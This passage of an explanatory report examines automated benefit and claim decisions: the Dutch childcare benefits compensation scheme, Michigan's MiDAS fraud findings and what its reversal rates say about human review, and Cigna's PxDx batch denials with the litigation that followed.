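The award includes damages of 25 percent of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for each half-year between the first bad news and the agency's decision. If the family that had to repay €11,520 over a missed €80 waited ten years, it would be due €2,880 and €10,000. With the original €11,520 added, the total would be €24,400, so the family would receive the scheme's minimum of €30,000. About 60 percent of recognised parents received exactly that amount. These awards account for just over €1.7 billion of the spending. The scheme also pays for debt relief, help from municipalities and payments to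 children and former partners.

The fuller assessment often changed the result. About 14,800 parents, roughly a third of all those the agency recognised, had first failed the quick test. The ministry attributes this to the second round having more time and information and giving parents more opportunity to tell their story. An independent panel also examined planned rejections. In 2025 it disagreed with the agency in just over three percent of cases, and the state secretary told parliament that the agency had always followed the panel's advice. The low disagreement rate could mean that the assessments were mostly sound or that the panel was too deferential.

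Parents who still disagreed often waited a long time. When a committee advises on an objection, the agency has 12 weeks to decide and can extend this once by six weeks. In late 2025 the committee's part alone took an average of 21 weeks. By the end of that year, courts had ordered the agency 17,937 times to make a decision by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79 percent. The agency upheld 37 percent of the objections it decided, at least in part. That figure excludes almost half of the closed objections, which ended in other ways, such as a settlement or withdrawal.

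Many parents also claim for losses that the basic award does not cover, such as a lost home or income. They had made more than 20,000 of these claims by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000. Palmen told parliament in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the committee that originally handled the claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. She conceded that the system had not been equipped for so many claims and had not complied with the law. The Council of State had ruled on 3 June that penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive to decide on time.

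The government now offers these parents two routes to compensation. They can tell their story to a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, which then determines the damage. Or they can use the online service MijnHerstel to indicate which losses they want compensated and receive an offer based on standard amounts. Four in five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three months and MijnHerstel can make an offer within one, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The foundation was completing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. Around 1,000 parents had registered with it and seen no further action. Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, cited a report in Trouw that parents had to wait 180 days before the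 foundation took up their claims.

Parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they must show the size of the loss and its connection with the childcare benefit. Some will have to look for proof of events from more than ten years ago, a problem that recipients of Robodebt notices also faced.

The scheme has also drawn criticism for paying too many people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, which would be almost half of the total. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that, according to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings and that this delayed help for genuine victims.

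Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute is about parents who lost the benefit for supposedly not answering letters. She argued that the tax authority's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent responded. Settling each case would mean repeating the full assessment, which she refuses to do because it would cause delay and distress. NRC's figure therefore remains an allegation, and the government has no count of its own.

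In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents, as Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. The bill would also give parents living abroad the same conditions for support as parents in the Netherlands.

Dutch News reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. That number does not show how many would have stayed with their parents without the debts. A reassessment of the files might have helped to answer this, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the one promised to the families would not go ahead for the time being.

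On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. According to van Arendonk (2026) in *Rechter oordeelt*, the court reasoned that the state could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm the children. The judgment is interim and concerns a single family. On 3 December three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the state secretary about it.

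## Michigan's unemployment system and fraud findings with and without staff

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. The computer made some of these findings alone, and staff took part in others. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined both groups. It reversed 85 percent of the computer-only findings and 44 percent of those involving staff. The two groups probably contained different kinds of case, so the difference in reversal rates may not measure the effect of human review.

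### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan ordered the system after the 2008 financial crisis. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and that the state auditor thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired CSG Government Solutions to manage the project and FAST Enterprises to build the software.

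Five claimants later sued the contractors and several agency officials in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. According to the court's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS compared claimants' reports with the wages that employers declared each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, a version of income averaging that covered a shorter period.

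MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question was multiple choice. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information on purpose.

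Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 by post. MiDAS treated silence as proof of intentional fraud, whereas Robodebt had treated it as grounds for a debt. Many people never saw the questionnaire. The system looked back six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped claiming and had little reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud. MiDAS kept sending letters to the same addresses even after the post office returned them as undeliverable.

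The penalty was usually four times the overpayment, or twice if the overpayment was under $500, and claimants also owed repayment and interest of one percent a month. One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded that she repay the $362 it had paid her for each week, a total of $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824.

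After 30 days without an appeal, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the person's wages. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) reports that David Vela, an electrician, learned of his fraud finding when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent the finding to the wrong address two years earlier. A judge cleared him.

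### What staff did

Employees could carry out any stage of a case except generating the questionnaire. MiDAS recorded a user name beside each stage that an employee completed and "batch" beside each stage it completed itself, but it did not record how carefully employees worked. Employees who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees (chains of if-then rules) as the computer, so with the same information they would normally reach the same result. The plaintiffs at first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review, but they later dropped that claim and argued that the review was cursory at best.

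Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an agency employee typed his old answers into the system and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, "batch" moved the cases from awaiting a decision to closed. Pak did not answer two further questionnaires from the agency, apparently because he thought they were duplicates. One agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic decisions in his file. Another swore that she had decided the cases herself and would have considered his replies if he had sent any.

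In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries, and an examiner swore that he had made the decision and his manager had approved it. But the agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. She later gave the agency the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody sent the questionnaire again before the examiner found that she had committed fraud. He made that finding without her side of the story. She won her appeal in 2017.

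### What the agency said about staff

Before the lawsuits, the state treated the absence of staff as an advantage. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that the state's request for bids required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". But state law promised that a person would be involved. It required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and establish the facts, and the judge held that MiDAS clearly was not a representative.

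Claimants brought a federal class action, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In September a US Department of Labor official warned the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit.

That autumn the agency publicly promised that employees would start double-checking the computer's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By December 2016 its spokesman was saying that "trained staff investigates, reviews and makes the determination in all fraud cases", as quoted in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

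John Philo, a lawyer for claimants, disputed this in Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016), alleging that the agency was still deciding cases automatically. He described dozens of hearings at which the employee signing off on a case told the judge that there was no basis for fraud. Some of those cases may have begun before the change.

The agency's accounts of earlier years are hard to reconcile. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports the agency's acknowledgment that most cases from 2013 to 2015 had no human review at any stage. Yet the federal court records an agency estimate that about 14.8 percent of findings potentially came from automatic decisions. The two accounts may use different definitions. If opening a file or typing in an answer counts as staff involvement, a case can involve staff even though the computer made the decision.

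### Where the error rates come from

The final rates come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the period.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
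| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier, partial review of computer-only cases. By late 2016 the agency had re-examined 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). If the final computer-only group includes all of these cases, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the others in that group. It did not explain why the group had almost doubled.

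Some press accounts apply the 44 percent rate to about 31,000 cases. That number seems to be what remained of an early total of 53,633 after the first review, and it is larger than the staff group in the final count. The federal court's figure of 67,740 "individuals" is probably a count of cases, because it almost exactly equals the number of findings reviewed plus the 4,955 cases resolved on appeal. The agency put the number of people at 49,910.

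The reviewers asked whether the agency had overpaid the person and, if so, whether the person had tried to commit fraud. The agency said that in most reversals, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. A person whose fraud finding was reversed could therefore still owe money.

The reversal of a fraud finding did not prove that the claimant was honest, because the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. In the staff group, they also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Carr's statement that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people is also doubtful, because in May 2017 the agency gave that number for everyone whose cases it was reviewing, including people whose fraud findings it confirmed.

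### What the comparison can show

Staff did not receive a random selection of cases. The agency says that the computer started these cases and then referred them to an investigator, but does not give the criteria for referral. The published rates fit two very different accounts of what the investigators contributed.

Investigators could have approved every case unread and still produced the published error rates. This would happen if the computer alone handled the cases of people who never replied, and 85 percent of those accusations were wrong, while staff received cases with more evidence, such as a complaint from an employer, and 44 percent of those accusations were already wrong when they arrived.

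Suppose instead that staff received the same mix as the computer, so that 85 of every 100 people flagged had not committed fraud. Suppose also that investigators cleared 73 of those 85 and accused the other 12, along with the 15 who had committed fraud. Twelve of their 27 findings would be wrong, which is also 44 percent, but their review would have spared most of the innocent people a fraud finding. The agency re-examined only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so its figures leave out everyone staff had cleared.

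There is some evidence for both accounts. A federal monitoring report found that most of the fraud cases it examined were automatic decisions triggered by an unreturned questionnaire. Reviewers overturned all such findings, so the rule of treating silence as fraud would by itself have raised the computer's error rate. But CSG had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw it as too punitive. This suggests employees with real discretion had been clearing people.

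The comparison is better evidence that adding staff was not enough, since the agency could not support about 9,900 findings even with an investigator involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the staff group, shows that in 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. Most of these mistakes therefore came from averaging, and a more attentive investigator with the same figures could not have corrected them.

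### How the errors came to light

Lawyers and advocates who represented claimants saw the pattern first. Steve Gray, who directed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, called it "robo-fraud" in July 2015. Kruth reports that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Gray later ran the agency until he resigned in 2020.

The state's Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had affirmed only 8 percent of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). They had reversed, dismissed or modified the rest, or sent them back to the agency. Most of the accused had never appealed, so WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) overstates this result when it says the auditor found almost all of them innocent. A second audit,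 in April, found that the agency needed to give people the facts and reasons behind an accusation.

Federal officials had more leverage than the auditor. The Department of Labor found in November 2015 that the agency had broken federal law, partly because it decided that people had lied when no employee had assessed their credibility and intent. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed the state to review every case, and WDET reported that the state could lose $100 million in federal funding if it refused.

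Detroit Free Press journalists used a public records request to find another cause of the errors. Their report, reprinted in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, describes a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people of fraud without all the necessary information.

Levin also wanted an audit of the fund that received the penalties. It had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to balance the state budget. The growth shows that the state profited from the accusations, but it doesn't show that officials designed the system for that purpose.

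### Settlements, defences and compensation

The *Zynda* case settled in February 2017. The agency agreed to review fraud findings from the MiDAS period, and said the agreement formalised changes it had made since August 2015. An Associated Press report in the AI Incident Database describes a new state law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification. In August 2017 the agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million.

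In the other federal suit, *Cahoo*, five claimants sued officials and contractors for damages. The judge saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures had failed to meet basic requirements of due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing. But he refused to let the five sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case.

Moffet-Massey argued that automatic decisions were unprecedented when MiDAS began and that staff had no reason to think the rules prohibited them. She said she switched off the automatic decisions after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that the agency had ignored him. The defence could also cite weaknesses in the claimants' cases. Someone had opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online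 account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and two other claimants had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies.

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law then prohibited automatic decisions. CSG argued that it had not controlled the state's decisions. CSG had recommended clearer questionnaires, which the agency did not adopt, but it had also recommended averaging wages when neither side supplied better figures. The judge refused to dismiss the claims against the two companies but did not decide whether they were liable. He dismissed Pak's claim because Pak had suffered no constitutional injury. In June 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud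 Error*).

A suit against the agency itself was more successful. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it declared its findings against him "null and void", and it then returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a right.

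The court did not decide whether the agency had violated the plaintiffs' rights, and the state settled before trial. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a payment of $20 million to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each on average before any legal fees. Carr writes that the money was for the wider damage the accusations had done, since the state had already reimbursed lost benefits. Some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

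## Cigna's doctors and the batch denial of claims

Michigan had asked for software that could decide cases without staff, whereas Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had doctors sign off on denials that its software had prepared. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Patients have sued the company, and no court has yet decided whether the process was lawful.

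### What Cigna promised

Cigna insures or administers health plans for about 18 million people. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six members allege that Cigna's insurance policies promised that medical necessity decisions would be made "by a Medical Director". The policies also promised to give members "the specific reason or reasons" for any refusal.

The six also treat a slogan on Cigna's website, "we've got you covered", as a promise of a thorough review. Cigna (2024) answered that the phrase does not mention medical necessity and that the website warns of exclusions and limitations. That answer is persuasive, but it does not apply to the policies, whose wording is more specific.

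Cigna's denial letters made it seem that a doctor had decided the claim. In early 2022, Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a member in Maryland, a letter with a medical director's signature, refusing to pay for a blood test. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise before refusing a claim.

### How PxDx works

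Former executives told ProPublica that a nurse would normally screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore spent less by paying for a cheap test than by denying the claim.

In 2010 Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers and private equity firms on cutting health costs. He and his team developed a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. The steps below come from former employees' descriptions and The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*.

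1. Cigna lists certain tests and procedures, about 50 by its own count, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. For a vitamin D test, it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.
2. After treating a patient, the doctor or laboratory sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
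4. If the codes do not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches, without opening patients' files.
5. Cigna sends a letter explaining the refusal. The doctor can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, or the patient can appeal.

"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Two former doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

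Suppose a patient has a bone disease for which Cigna covers vitamin D tests, but a clerk at the clinic enters only the code for bone pain, which is not on Cigna's list of covered diagnoses for the test. The software sends the claim for denial. A medical director who opened the patient's file would see the disease and could approve payment, but one who saw only the codes for the test and the bone pain would have no reason to disagree with the software.

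### The internal records

The reporters used company documents and interviews with former employees, several of whom spoke anonymously. One spreadsheet listed medical directors by name and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each had handled. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter handled 121,000 cases in the first two months of 2022. Two others handled more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so the three accounted for most of the reported denials.

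Former doctors said the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica does not explain how the company measured the 1.2-second average. Some reviews could have been much longer, but there cannot have been many, because one ten-minute review in every 500 claims would use up all the time.

Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. The scorecard is evidence that managers monitored speed, but not that they rewarded doctors for denying claims. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

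A former official who helped conceive the process said that some executives thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the legal department had approved it.

In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs allege a rate of roughly 0.2 percent, but they took that number from a study of health plans sold on public insurance marketplaces. Cigna's estimate is better evidence of what the company expected from PxDx.

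### The savings from a nerve test

In 2014 Cigna considered adding autonomic nervous system testing to the list. The test helps doctors find out whether diabetes or an autoimmune disease has damaged a patient's nerves. It takes about an hour, requires no needles and costs a few hundred dollars. At the time, Cigna paid for the test regardless of the diagnosis, without reviewing the claims.

A company presentation estimated that listing the test would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving roughly $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per refused claim. If a full review by a nurse and a doctor cost $200 per denial, a cautious reading of the executives' "few hundred dollars", it would cost more than the denial saved.

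| Per year | Full review | Batch sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Medical costs avoided | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Cost of processing 17,800 denials | $3.56 million | Very little |
| Net result | Loss of $1.16 million | Gain of nearly $2.4 million |

Under these assumptions, refusing the claims saved money only if doctors spent little or no time on them. A review that cost more than $135 per denial would have wiped out the saving.

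Few patients were likely to appeal a denial. If 5 percent did, Cigna would receive about 890 appeals a year over the nerve test. Even if it lost all of them, about 16,900 denials would stand.

Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience" and might increase patients' out-of-pocket costs, but it added the test anyway. The presentation is strong evidence of a financial motive, because staff wrote down the expected savings years before anyone sued, but it does not show that the patients needed the tests. Cigna planned to keep paying for the test for some conditions, and Muney said the system was meant to prevent claims for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. An insurer can have good reasons to refuse a useless test, but a doctor who does not open a patient's file can easily miss that the test was useful for that patient.

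### Van Terheyden's appeal

Van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in the autumn of 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test "not medically necessary".

He appealed, and a second medical director upheld the refusal in April 2022. The second letter stated that his records did not show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had ordered the test to find out whether he had one. He then asked for an external review, which his plan allowed. In late June, seven months after the test, an outside doctor examined his medical record and found the test had been justified, and Cigna paid for it.

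The second medical director apparently had access to van Terheyden's records and still made a poor decision, so opening the file does not guarantee a good review. One successful appeal does not establish how many other PxDx denials were wrong, but it shows how persistent even a patient with medical training might need to be to get one corrected.

### Cigna's defence

Before publication, ProPublica asked Cigna whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company called that description "incorrect" and the reporting "biased and incomplete", but repeatedly declined to give details. On 27 July 2023, three days after members filed the California lawsuit, Cigna Healthcare (2023) published a fuller response.

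Cigna said PxDx was designed to pay doctors faster. The company says it automatically pays 94 percent of PxDx claims, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all its claims. In a broadcast interview carried by OPB, the reporter Maya Miller agreed that the software automatically approves claims whose codes match.

Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, rejected faster payment as an explanation. "They were paying all these claims before. Then they weren't," he told ProPublica. Howrigon did not help develop PxDx, and he is not a neutral witness because he now runs a company that helps doctors in disputes with insurers. But the nerve test presentation supports his account for that procedure, because Cigna had been paying for it without review.

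The 94 percent figure covers claims that never reached a doctor. A better measure of the doctors' role would be how often they overrode the software and approved payment for a claim whose codes did not match. Cigna does not give that number in its public explanation.

Cigna also stresses that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they do not prevent anyone from receiving care. This is correct, and ProPublica included the point in its original article. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors and laboratories in its network should not bill them for a PxDx denial. In those cases, the provider bears the cost. But van Terheyden received a bill, and Cigna's presentation anticipated higher costs for some patients.

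Cigna Healthcare says the software is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Neither the leaked documents nor the former employees' accounts suggest that PxDx used artificial intelligence. The statement that it is not an algorithm is less convincing, because a fixed procedure for comparing codes is ordinarily called an algorithm. The label could matter under newer state laws that restrict algorithms, but it does not affect whether a doctor reviewed a claim.

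Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare's checks. ProPublica had reported that Medicare's system stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds. Cigna says Medicare does refuse claims if the diagnosis code does not fit Medicare's coverage guidelines. It also says its own process is more generous because a medical director is available to discuss the decision with the patient's doctor.

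Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, not to its own profits. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and was certain that it had helped the company's bottom line. Both claims could be partly right, because some employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire Cigna only to administer the plan, while Cigna bears the cost of other plans. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna funded the plans of five of the six people who sued. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported that Cigna had provided no evidence of how much it saved or how much it passed on.

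Cigna described the doctors' work in more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions. Cigna said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It also argued that doctors could work efficiently because they could rely on coverage policies based on medical research.

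On this account, the doctors saw the codes that the software had already compared, and Cigna did not claim that they read the patient's medical records. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how carefully the doctors looked than about what they looked at. Cigna argues that the codes are enough when a policy covers a procedure only for certain diagnoses. That may be reasonable for a chemical peel, but it is harder to defend for a blood test, which a doctor may order because the diagnosis is still uncertain.

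Cigna's lawyers also defend the company by citing ProPublica's account of Muney's view that PxDx allowed Cigna to "cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny". But Muney is also the source of the statement that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, which contradicts Cigna's account.

### Inquiries by Congress and regulators

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote to Cigna on 16 May 2023 (Business Insurance, *House panel asks Cigna for details on controversial claims denials*, 2023). Its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, asked for all memoranda analysing whether PxDx was legal. She also asked how many claims each medical director had denied, and how often patients had appealed and won. These records could show whether the doctors ever exercised independent judgment.

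In her letter, Rodgers noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about 80 percent of those appeals. If PxDx denials were similar, she wrote, many patients were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. The comparison is weak because prior authorisation takes place before treatment and often concerns more expensive care, whereas PxDx applies to cheap tests that patients have already had.

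Cigna welcomed the chance to explain PxDx to regulators and accused ProPublica of creating misleading impressions. It gave four examples. The first two were that Cigna denied patients care and that it gave doctors incentives to refuse payment, but ProPublica said it had never made either claim. The third was that Cigna used PxDx for all claims, although the article had explicitly said otherwise. The fourth concerned who benefited from the savings.

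Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would struggle to comply with state law if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". Mike Kreidler, Washington's insurance commissioner, said he and his counterparts in other states were searching their records for complaints that seemed to describe automatic denials. California's insurance department said it was looking closely at how insurers handled claims, and Delaware's said the reporting would probably warrant a closer look.

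A senior official at the US Department of Labor, which oversees many employer plans, called the practice "very concerning". Two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. All these responses came within weeks of the original report, and none included a finding that Cigna had broken the law.

Congress returned to the wider subject on 22 January 2026, when two House committees questioned the heads of five health companies, including Cigna's chief executive. *Health insurance CEOs grilled on high costs of care* (Office of Rep. Schrier, 2026) lists premiums, prior authorisation and claim denials among the topics.

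### The March 2025 ruling

Suzanne Kisting-Leung had an ultrasound in August 2022 because her doctor suspected she was at risk of ovarian cancer. She says Cigna refused to pay on the ground that the scan was not medically necessary, leaving her with a $198 bill. The case *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* began in a federal court in California in July 2023.

By 2024 she and five others were claiming under ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, that Cigna owed them benefits and had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to run an employer's health plan in the interests of its members. They also claimed that Cigna had violated California's unfair competition law by letting software make decisions that state law reserves for clinicians.

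Cigna asked Judge Dale Drozd to dismiss the case. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed only part of it. Cigna (2025) later responded to the remaining allegations, and the table includes its admissions.

| Plaintiff | Treatment described in the suit | Did PxDx handle the claim? | What survived the ruling |
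|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Ultrasounds | No, the judge found | Nothing |
| Thornhill | Tests after finding an unusual mole | No, the judge found | Nothing |
| Bredlow | Fertility treatment | No, the judge found | Nothing |
| Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Yes, according to her | Fiduciary and state-law claims |
| Rentsch | Spinal injections | Cigna admits using it for some drug tests | Fiduciary claim |
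| Abbas | Monitoring linked to back surgery, and a spinal injection | Cigna admits using it for some services | Fiduciary and state-law claims |

Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to Kisting-Leung, Thornhill or Bredlow. Cigna's records indicated other reasons for its decisions. The company had told Kisting-Leung that her plan did not cover the ultrasounds, and it had closed Thornhill's claim after asking for medical records that never arrived. Bredlow's complaint described a missing or invalid billing code.

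The three argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they produced no evidence of this. One of them was the woman after whom the lawsuit, the best known about PxDx, is named. Drozd found that PxDx had not handled their claims and that they therefore could not sue over it. On this point he weighed evidence instead of assuming that the plaintiffs were right.

Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. To succeed, they had to identify terms in their plans that entitled them to the treatments. Kisting-Leung had relied on Cigna's coverage policy, which lists ultrasounds as necessary when a doctor suspects pelvic disease, but he treated that policy as a guideline, not part of her plan. The plaintiffs had therefore not adequately alleged that Cigna refused to pay anything it owed. The remaining claims concerned how Cigna made its decisions.

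Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims. Drozd rejected this reading of the plans. He held that a requirement for a medical director to determine medical necessity could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached this conclusion even while assuming that the law gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret the plans.

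Drozd reasoned similarly about California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm" when spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employer plans, but not laws that regulate insurance. Drozd decided that California's rule regulates insurance, partly because it prevents insurers from offering a cheaper policy that lets someone other than a clinician decide. He also thought the rule made insurers likely to pay more claims.

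Drozd had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so these passages do not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or left the decision to software. The plaintiffs took the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so the ruling does not independently confirm it. The ruling matters more for how Drozd interpreted the promise. If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, Cigna will have difficulty defending itself by pointing to a doctor's signature.

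Rentsch's case also complicated the allegation of secrecy. He said he first learned of PxDx from ProPublica's article, but according to his own complaint, a 2016 denial letter had mentioned it. Drozd ruled that Rentsch's state-law claim was too late because the letter gave him enough information to discover the practice. The fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depended on what Rentsch actually knew, and he might not have understood from the letter what PxDx was. Cigna has since denied sending that letter but admits sending him another about drug tests later that year.

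### The lawsuits in late 2026

Drozd gave the plaintiffs a chance to repair the dismissed claims, but they went ahead with the remaining ones, and the case moved to discovery. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had also begun questioning Cigna's witnesses under oath. The records and testimony could settle questions the leaked spreadsheet leaves open, including how Cigna measured review times and how often doctors rejected the software's result.

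The August filing names only two plaintiffs, Dababneh and Rentsch. They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx, but they need the judge's permission to do so. They argue that a single process affected all these people in the same way. Cigna replies that each procedure has its own coverage policy, that some patients appealed and others did not, and that many never had to pay a bill. A similar request failed in the Michigan litigation over MiDAS, partly because human input varied from case to case. If the evidence shows that Cigna's doctors treated almost every PxDx claim alike, the plaintiffs will have a stronger argument than the Michigan claimants did.

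A second proposed class action over PxDx, listed in Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), began in Connecticut in November 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss this one too, arguing that the plaintiffs relied on a misleading article and misunderstood the process. Lawyers in the two cases now coordinate so that Cigna's witnesses need to testify only once.

In August 2026, both sides in the California case proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent the wider group, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

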